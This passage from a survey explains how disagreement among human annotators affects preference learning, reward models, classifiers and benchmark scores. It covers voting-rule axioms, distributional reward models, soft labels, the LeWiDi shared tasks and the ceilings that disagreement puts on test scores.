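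Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of model to calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people's choices follow them. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

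(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives a minimum distortion of 2.53. Even the best method might therefore deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is always higher than this minimum but no more than its square, which is 6.4 at β = 5.

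The losses can be greater in RLHF, because developers usually limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. Suppose annotators mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the model almost never produces. The scores of A and B then depend on how each does against C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may lose to C slightly less often than A does and so score higher, even though the great majority prefer A. The limit keeps the model from switching to C, so it learns to give B. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues designed these cases to be as unfavourable as possible, so the cases do not show how much utility real chatbots lose.

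### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers first find out where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

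where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an answer's results are more erratic than its mean would suggest, it gets a large s. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. To describe a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A low r² indicates that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. In a simulation where a coin toss decided the value of some items, ordinary training reproduced the Borda count, while the new method assigned a wide range of values to each item that depended on the toss.

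The main experiment used Anthropic's early preference data. Annotators had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and which goal they used was meant to be the hidden context. But the prompts in the two parts differed so much that a model could infer the goal from them, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful output.

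| Labels used | Type of score | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

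The cautious versions rank answers by the bottom 1% of their range instead of the mean. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its bottom end is low. The cautious ten-score version reduced the number of harmful choices from 47 with a single score to 25, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The other cautious version reduced the number only to 38, a reduction that could be due to chance.

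The mean-and-deviation version had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method did detect the missing information. But the ten-score version had an r² of 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, so no fixed r² value can be used to identify a mixed dataset.

This experiment did not test whether the method can find differences between people, because the hidden context was an instruction and a language model supplied half of the labels. Since hidden context also includes random mistakes, a wide range may mean that people hold opposite views or that they could not decide. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range makes sense for dangerous requests, but elsewhere it could rule out answers that matter a great deal to a minority.

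### Choosing a voting rule

A reward model trained on many people's choices applies some voting rule, whether or not the developer chose it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately and draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In their example, three rules pick three different winners from the same 23 votes. Four voters rank the options ABC from best to worst, 4 rank them ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Borda count, which gives each option points according to its rank on each ballot, elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that contradict those already accepted, elects B.

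Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining preferences can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A, its ranking of A and B depends only on people's preferences between those two, and no one person dictates the result. Borda count fails the third condition, which is why C could affect whether A or B ranked higher.

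A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training applies Copeland's rule, as Halpern and colleagues point out. This rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so it would choose A in the earlier example. However, it counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer can calculate both Borda and Copeland rankings from the share of people who prefer each answer in each pair. A model that predicts those shares would let the developer choose between the two rules later. Conitzer and colleagues propose that a jury rank several answers to each prompt, so the developer can apply an explicit rule before training the reward model. This requires several annotators for every prompt.

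Social choice theorists judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Unanimity requires that an answer everyone prefers to another get the higher score. Majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produce that ranking. Borda count meets only the first. Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training can fail both when the reward model calculates scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features, because it can then no longer set each score freely.

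Their counterexample is easier to follow with invented labels. A reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its length and warmth. Sixty percent of annotators value length and warmth equally, and the other 40% dislike length and are indifferent to warmth. They compare three answers whose length and warmth, measured from some baseline, are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Every pair splits 60–40 in favour of the longer answer, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. But the second answer has one more unit of both length and warmth than the third, while the first has only one more unit of length than the second. The two score increases can be equal only if warmth has no weight, so the model rewards only length, at about 0.27 per unit. Both groups would prefer an answer 0.1 units shorter and 0.2 units warmer than the third, the first group because it is warmer and the second because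 it is shorter, but the model scores it lower than the third.

More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of fixed width, with limits on their parameters. They treat principles as voters, so when unanimity fails, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score. For weighted sums, they could restore unanimity by spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways answers can differ and making every difference the same size, but majority consistency could still fail. Real data is far less regular, but the proof suggests that developers could reduce such failures by changing which pairs they collect.

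Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, favouring answers that win the most head-to-head contests and skipping any that the model could not place there without breaking a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a weighted sum of features could reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Because the corrections cannot help with new answers, they also developed a version that penalises the underlying model for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with individual annotators' choices, this version broke unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

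The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in large reward models. Perfect unanimity is also rare. Halpern and colleagues still consider the failures worth studying because a method that contradicts a unanimous preference ignores the strongest agreement people can express.

### Minorities, mixtures and personal models

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use a separate reward model for each group of annotators. They prove that the distance between a shared reward model and the one suited to a particular group is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The guaranteed mismatch is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. In an experiment based on film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred short text.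 Ordinary RLHF produced highly positive text that did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity.

The method uses expectation-maximisation, the procedure used to fit Dawid and Skene's model, to sort annotators into groups, and fits a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to maximise its score from whichever group is worst off.

This does not always favour the people with the most at stake. In the example with utilities of 1 and 10, suppose the model gives answer A with probability q. The first group's average utility is q, and the second group's is 10 × (1 − q). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 10/11. The model would give A 91% of the time because the first group has so little to gain from either answer. Average utility would be 0.91, compared with 4 for always giving B. The result also depends on how the utilities are scaled, and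 people's choices do not show which scale is right. If the developer rescaled them so that each group's favourite answer was worth 1, the model would give each answer half the time.

Sorting people into groups also requires more than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one choice per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split into strongly opposed halves.

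Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. The developer first trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training then compares the language model's answers with those of other versions of itself, aiming for a strategy whose answers would lose to those of any other strategy at most half the time. Such a strategy may mix several answers. In the example with 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. The strategy that meets the goal gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

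Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, 2.53 at β = 5, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point. However, it gives minorities no special protection. If one answer beats all the others and nothing restricts the model, Nash learning always gives that answer, even if its majority is only 51%. When the method mixes answers, two people who ask the same question may get different replies by chance.

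Personal reward models would give each user in the utility example their favourite answer and raise average utility to 4.6. Developers cannot collect thousands of comparisons from every user, but Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each person's taste as a combination of a few shared components and estimate it from a handful of choices. This approach can work even when people choose inconsistently. If a person's choices all depend on the same taste but go against it 20% of the time, the majority of five choices will go against it only about 6% of the time.

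Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models may also narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Conitzer and colleagues add that some systems have to be shared, such as one that a national government adopts for all its citizens, and that separate systems for separate groups might conflict. The length and warmth of a chatbot's answers are easy to personalise, but a user's own preference cannot settle whether the chatbot should help with a dangerous request, because that decision affects other people too.

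### Variation as an end in itself

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself") argues that developers should preserve variation in preference data because it embodies the diversity of human values, not only because it might improve a model. This extends the perspectivist case against single class labels to preference data.

The paper recommends recruiting annotators as a survey would, to match the population the system will serve. It also recommends publishing each annotator's choices, as HelpSteer2 did after first releasing only average scores, and collecting ratings and written comments alongside comparisons. A system that has to reach a single decision could do as courts do when they issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

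These recommendations are useful even to a developer who rejects the principle, because fitting group or personal models requires knowing who chose what. The principle is harder to apply, because developers have no reliable way to separate legitimate variation from errors or from preferences that people invent on the spot. A developer who preserves all the variation still has to decide which answer the chatbot gives.

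### Answers that never match

When annotators write their own answers, developers cannot count votes, because each answer would get only one vote. Alexander Braylan and Matthew Lease, whose work includes *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation*, instead measure how far apart the answers are. Their simplest method selects the answer with the smallest average distance to the others. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, this is the same as choosing the most common answer, so the method extends ordinary voting to text.

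Suppose four people each summarise the same message in one sentence. We can measure the distance between two summaries by dividing the number of words that appear in only one of them by the number of distinct words in the pair.

| Summary | Average distance to the others |
|---|---|
| The meeting was moved to Friday. | 0.34 |
| The meeting moved to Friday. | 0.35 |
| They moved the meeting to Friday. | 0.40 |
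| The meeting was cancelled. | 0.68 |

The method correctly isolates the fourth summary, which contradicts the others. But the first summary ranks above the second only because it shares the word "was" with the fourth. Counting words also puts "The meeting was not moved to Friday" closer to the first summary than any other sentence in the table is, although it means the opposite. A developer therefore needs a distance that reflects what matters in the task, and choosing one is much like writing guidelines for a classification task.

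Braylan and Lease also estimate each annotator's reliability from how far their answers tend to be from everyone else's. This method shares the idea behind Dawid and Skene's model and its main weakness, so an annotator who writes well but in an unusual style will look unreliable.

Selecting the most central answer works best when the answers are meant to convey the same content, as translations and summaries are. For the career question, suppose two people write brisk advice, two write gentle advice, and a fifth writes something halfway between. If brisk and gentle answers are one unit apart, the average distance to the other four answers is 0.5 for the halfway answer and 0.625 for each of the others. The method therefore picks the halfway answer, even though the other four writers preferred a more definite style.

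Developers can also merge answers. Some kinds of annotation are easy to merge. For boxes drawn around an object in a photograph, for example, a developer can average the coordinates. Text can't be averaged this way, so a person or a model has to write the merged version. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* describes an experiment in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by turning their written views into a shared statement. Since nobody in the group wrote the merged text, the members have to read and approve it before anyone can treat it as their view. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that selects several winners and presenting them to the user as a list of typical answers.

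## What models learn from combined and uncombined labels

When developers combine votes before training, they assume the discarded votes contain little a model could use. Researchers test this by training one copy of a model on a single combined label per item and another on every annotator's label, then comparing the two on new items.

### Early experiments with classifiers

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, a dataset called CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on either the distribution of labels for each image (soft labels) or a single label per image. On new photographs from the same source, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less similar photographs, such as zebras that the network had to classify as horses,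 accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

The benefit came from people's answers about each image as well as from softer targets. For one network, the loss on held-out human labels was 0.54 after training on single labels, 0.42 when every image had the average distribution for its class, and 0.34 when each image had its own distribution. It was 0.35 when the network trained on single labels drawn at random from people's answers to each image. The last two results should be close because the average loss over individual votes equals the loss on the vote share. A developer can therefore get the effect of soft labels by training on every vote.

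These gains could occur even if the dissenting answers were wrong. Ordinary error is enough to explain the amount of disagreement in CIFAR-10H, and when some people mistake a blurred cat for a dog, their labels still give a network useful information about how similar cats and dogs look.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, also kept track of who gave each label, which soft labels leave out. Their model processes a post once, predicts each annotator's label separately, and outputs the majority of those predictions. They argue that majority labels can be inconsistent because different people label different posts. Two posts containing the same insult may get opposite labels only because one group of annotators was stricter.

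They tested the model on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three annotators per post. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the majority) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). F1 was 59.5 with separate predictions and 57.3 with majority labels. The model trained on majority labels flagged about 40% more posts than the annotators' majority had, while the model with separate predictions flagged about as many as the majority. Raising the threshold at which the majority-label model flags a post might have achieved some of the same gain.

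The approach needs many labels from each annotator. Training an entirely separate model for each annotator lowered F1 to 53.5. On six emotion recognition tasks, the model with separate predictions for each annotator beat the one trained on majority labels on only two. It did so on four when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Its predictions gave a better estimate of how much annotators disagreed than standard measures of a model's confidence. A model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well, so a developer who only wants that estimate does not need to model each annotator.

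*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and makes one prediction per group. This outperformed both majority labels and separate models for individual annotators. It may have outperformed the individual models because pooling similar annotators provides more training labels for each point of view.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

In the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, research teams compete by testing systems on the same data that annotators disagreed on. The 2021 edition covered six datasets of text and images, and the 2023 edition concentrated on subjective judgements such as misogyny and offensiveness. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which asked teams to predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would give, or both.

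Earlier editions of LeWiDi scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy, the loss commonly used to train classifiers. These scores are hard to interpret because even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on an evenly split two-way item, compared with 0 on a unanimous one. The 2025 edition used two distances that are 0 whenever the prediction is perfect. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each class. The Wasserstein distance, used for ordered scales, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines this work as the amount moved times the distance it moves.

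In one item from the competition, someone answers "hi!" with "hi", and four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of 6. The table compares two invented predictions.

| | Share at 1 | Share at 2 | Share at 3 | Share at 6 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | | |
| Prediction X | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Prediction Y | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

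Both predictions misplace half of the total, so their Manhattan distances are equal. Prediction Y has the larger Wasserstein distance because it puts that half at the far end of the scale.

With few annotators, the Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic and three of them label it. All three will say "toxic" 73% of the time. A model that predicts 90% has an average distance of 0.29 from the three annotators' labels, while one that predicts 100% has an average distance of 0.20. Cross-entropy would favour the accurate prediction of 90%.

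Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. The baseline in the table below always predicts the most frequent distribution or label. Scores for individual labels are error rates for the irony and inference tasks, and average distances, as a share of the scale, for the other two.

| Task | Distribution, baseline | Distribution, best team | Individual labels, baseline | Individual labels, best team |
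|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 6-point scale | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase, 11-point scale | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Inference, 3 classes | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The best systems improved most on paraphrase and inference, where the same four annotators labelled every item and explained their labels. The leading teams used those explanations, which can reveal the labels they were written for, so their systems may do worse on data without explanations. On irony, only the winning team predicted individual labels significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 506 annotators may have been too many to model. But several teams beat the baseline on the sarcasm dataset, which had 872 annotators and fewer labels from each.

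The three teams that ranked highest overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined them into a distribution. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winner's predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models did benefit from them, especially from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well a system would predict a new annotator's labels. The competition also had no baseline trained on majority labels, so its results show which methods predict disagreement best but not whether those methods lead to better decisions.

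Chen and colleagues used the paraphrase and inference datasets to train language models to reproduce a particular annotator's label and explanation. Prompting a model with 50 of the annotator's annotations gave unstable results, and fine-tuning on them worked better. Also training the model to prefer that annotator's response over other annotators' responses to the same item improved results further.

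### Where models trained on majority labels go wrong

A model's average score can hide how it handles disputed items. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. They seem to have been careful, since they repeated their own label on 93% of the comments they saw again in a later batch.

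Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on the majority labels and prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, with the annotators' definition of sexism. The three models disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When three annotators split two to one, each disagrees with the majority a third of the time on average, so on contested comments the models matched the majority about as often as a typical annotator did.

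The errors on unanimous comments are more worrying. The trained models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist. One coder examined 73 comments that both trained models missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21, a generalisation about women was buried in a longer story, and 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them in a way that reinforced those roles. Nine blamed victims, and nine contained sarcasm or insults aimed at one woman.

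GPT-5.6 Terra tended to make the opposite mistake. Of 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both trained models passed, 35 gave religious or modesty advice. One, which none of the three annotators considered sexist, told a woman that wearing the hijab was an obligation for Muslims. The trained models had learned how local annotators distinguished such advice from sexism, even though they were trained only on majority labels.

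Keeping the annotators' votes instead of reducing them to a majority label did not improve the models' decisions. Macro-F1, which averages F1 over both classes, was between 0.751 and 0.755 whether the models learned from majority labels, soft labels or each annotator's labels. The average Manhattan distance between the predictions and the annotators' votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 when the models predicted each annotator's labels separately. However, soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones, as would happen if the models became less certain about everything.

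Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well the models separated contested comments from unanimous ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen contested comment a higher score for likely disagreement than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The trained models scored 0.58 to 0.67, and a simple word-counting model scored about 0.59. A moderation team that relied on any of them to find contested comments for human review would miss many and review a lot of undisputed ones.

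### Whether to drop disputed items from classification data

If disputed items contain mostly noise, a model should improve when developers remove them. *RA-DPO* (2026) tested this for sexism detection with labels from six annotators. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The annotators split evenly on 12% of the 5,536 training pairs. Removing those pairs did not improve the models. Scores were 1.0 percentage point lower for one model and 0.4 points lower for another than with a random draw that kept the pairs.

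Items on which annotators split evenly were harmful only when a model trained on them alone. GPT-4o scored 0.724 when prompted, but 0.653 after training only on these items. Training on the 554 most reliable pairs also did worse than training on 554 random pairs. This gap disappeared when the selection kept the original mix of agreement levels, which suggests that a model needs difficult cases as well as easy ones.

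For classification, the evidence therefore gives little reason to discard disputed items. Majority vote is adequate when a system needs one decision per item and developers accept the majority's standard. In most of these experiments, decisions were scored against majority labels, which favours models trained on those labels. Even so, models trained on individual votes usually did about as well or slightly better. Keeping the votes seldom makes decisions worse, so it is the safer default when developers may later want to change a threshold or estimate disagreement. Predicting each annotator's labels separately is worth the extra work mainly when the same people have labelled many items.

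### Reward models on divided pairs

For generative tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours one answer less strongly when people disagree about which answer is better. They used the individual judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets in which they had studied the causes of disagreement, to train reward models starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot. One version learned from the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, and another learned from every annotator's verdict. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

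Training on every verdict made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive on all kinds of pairs, not only on those that divided annotators. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability of the favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The drops for HelpSteer2 were smaller, from 0.75 to 0.72 on the first kind of pair and from 0.67 to 0.63 on the second.

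Zhang and colleagues found that the models were about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. For HelpSteer2, they also trained models to predict annotators' scores on the five-point scale. With majority labels, the average gap between two answers' predicted scores was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties, so the model was somewhat less decisive when annotators disagreed. But the gap rose to 1.34 on the most divided pairs, where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

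A single score per answer cannot show whether annotators are divided between two answers. The scores should be close both when everyone finds the answers equally good and when half of the annotators love one and half love the other.

Their alternative gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, as in the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but learns from more of what annotators said. If annotators' scores for answers A and B have a correlation of ρ, the difference between the scores has

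mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

During training, ρ is higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference for A. The same limits apply in reverse for B. Training then adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted shares match the annotators' verdicts.

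Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 1, the model predicts that 31% of annotators strongly prefer A and fewer than 1% strongly prefer B. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, it predicts sizeable opposing groups, with 43% strongly preferring A and 20% strongly preferring B.

A second design predicts how many annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The table shows how often each reward model matched annotators' choices and how well it identified strongly divided pairs.

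| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and deviation, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and deviation, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five possible scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

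For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement, which gave AUROCs slightly below 0.5. This could be because ties also produce small gaps and would be counted as disagreement. On each dataset, the best new model improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the single-score models trained on the same data. Single-score models were about equally accurate whether they were trained on majority labels or on every annotator's label.

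An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided. If the model's scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about one in five of the 11% of pairs with the most divisive scores would be strongly divided, compared with one in nine in a random selection. The scores are therefore too inaccurate for removing pairs automatically. The experiment also stopped at the reward model, so it does not show whether a chatbot trained with the new scores would treat divided questions differently.

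### Choosing preference pairs by agreement

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) varied annotator agreement while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. It drew four sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range and a random sample. Among the pairs with many votes, one pair of summaries about a road trip split annotators 11 to 11, while another, about a relationship, had a vote of 22 to 0.

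They trained a reward model on each set. The balanced range gave the highest accuracy on new pairs, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly worst. They also measured rank correlations between each model's scores and the expert ratings in SummEval.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
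| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree when one summary is plainly better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. Closer pairs can teach it about coherence and relevance. But the balanced range did worst of the three useful sets on factual consistency, and the random sample had the highest average across the four qualities. The results therefore support keeping a mixture of clear and close pairs more strongly than engineering a particular mixture.

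The lowest-agreement set probably did badly because its labels were nearly random. If 55% of people prefer summary A, a majority of three annotators will choose B 43% of the time.

They then used the reward models to train a small summarising model. The balanced range gave the best summaries and the lowest-agreement set the worst, while the highest-agreement set did not improve results on two of the three measures. All three were versions of ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. ROUGE is a weak test of the claim about coherence, because its correlations with experts' coherence ratings were only 0.07 to 0.25.

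*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a chatbot in commercial use. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the developers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the labels including conflicting ones, or on one random label per pair. The models trained on unfiltered labels performed strongly on a test set of unanimous pairs, so conflicting labels did not stop them from learning widely shared preferences. The published comparison covers only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

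### Effects on the finished language model

Fewer experiments measure the language model that users would talk to. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels, which limits how many such experiments researchers can run.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement by fine-tuning language models with each and measuring the toxicity of their output. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority vote and nearly six times as effective as using only items with full consensus. Requiring consensus usually leaves less training data, which could partly explain its poor result. Data volume is less likely to explain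 why averaging beat majority vote, since both normally give one label per item. The ranking might differ for other goals, such as helpfulness or style.

Developers can also filter out people instead of pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimated how attentive each user was and dropped the least attentive 20% before training with DPO. The final model's average reward rose by more than 10%, even though it learned from less data. But the users were simulated, so the researchers knew that inattention caused errors in their data.

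*RE-PO* (2025) used labels from MultiPref's 227 human annotators and gave more weight to the annotators it estimated to be reliable, with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbot answers, the length-corrected win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the procedure risks penalising unusual tastes, and a single overall win rate would not show the harm to people who have them.

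That problem may arise even without such weighting. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked a model trained with standard DPO on conflicting preferences. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the majority's chosen answers, while its margins for the minority's chosen answers became more negative.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Where they measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
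| Zhang and colleagues | Majority labels, all labels and score distributions | Reward model |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Unanimous pairs, all labels and random labels | Reward model |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Levels of agreement | Reward model and final summariser |
| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* | Five ways of handling disagreement | Final language model |
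| *Users as Annotators* | All users and the more attentive 80% | Final language model |
| *RE-PO* | Equal and reliability-based weights | Final language model |
| *No Preference Left Behind* | Majority and minority preferences during training | Language model's preference margins |

Keeping all the votes is the better default for preference data, because it did not noticeably reduce reward models' accuracy and it outperformed majority vote in the one direct comparison of finished models. None of these experiments supports discarding every disputed pair. The case for keeping pairs is weaker when annotators split almost evenly, because models learn little from such pairs if developers give each one a majority label. Even when trained on every vote, a reward model that gives a single score does not detect when people disagree about a response.

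Removing careless annotators has more support than removing disputed pairs, if developers identify carelessness from repeated or control items and not from disagreement alone.

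## How disagreement affects the evaluation of AI systems

When annotators disagree about the labels in a test, a model can lose marks for giving an answer that many people would also give.

### The highest score a test allows

Suppose a toxicity test has 100 comments. Annotators all agree about 60 of them and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 40. If one annotator supplies the answer key for each comment, a model scores highest on average by always giving the majority's view. It would match the key on all 60 agreed comments and about 28 of the disputed ones, for a score of about 88%. A careful person who reports their own view would score about 83% on average, because they sometimes hold the minority view.

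| Who supplied the answer key | Average score for a careful person | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 83% | 88% |
| The majority of three annotators | 85% | 91% |
| The majority of a very large group | 88% | 100% |

Even with the best possible answer key, a careful person scores 12 points below perfect. Omar and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell whether a model's score on a task is good without knowing what people would score on it.

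A model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another. When each comment is labelled by one annotator, a careful person scores 83%, which is also the rate at which two people agree. A model can reach 88% just by learning which label most people would choose. A model that matches the answer key more often than annotators match one another therefore does not necessarily have better judgement than they do.

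With real data, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the labels they have. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested how reliable such estimates are for emotion recognition. When one annotator supplies the key, the lowest error rate any model can expect is

lowest error = average over items of (1 − share of people who would choose the most common label)

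In the example this is 12%. If a classifier were wrong 20% of the time, 60% of its errors would be unavoidable.

Estimates of the lowest possible error are unreliable when each item has only a few labels, because a small group is often unanimous by chance. If people split 70 to 30 on each comment and three of them label it, the estimate averages 21%, but the true figure is 30%. Annotators' mistakes can instead raise the estimate by making items look more disputed than they are.

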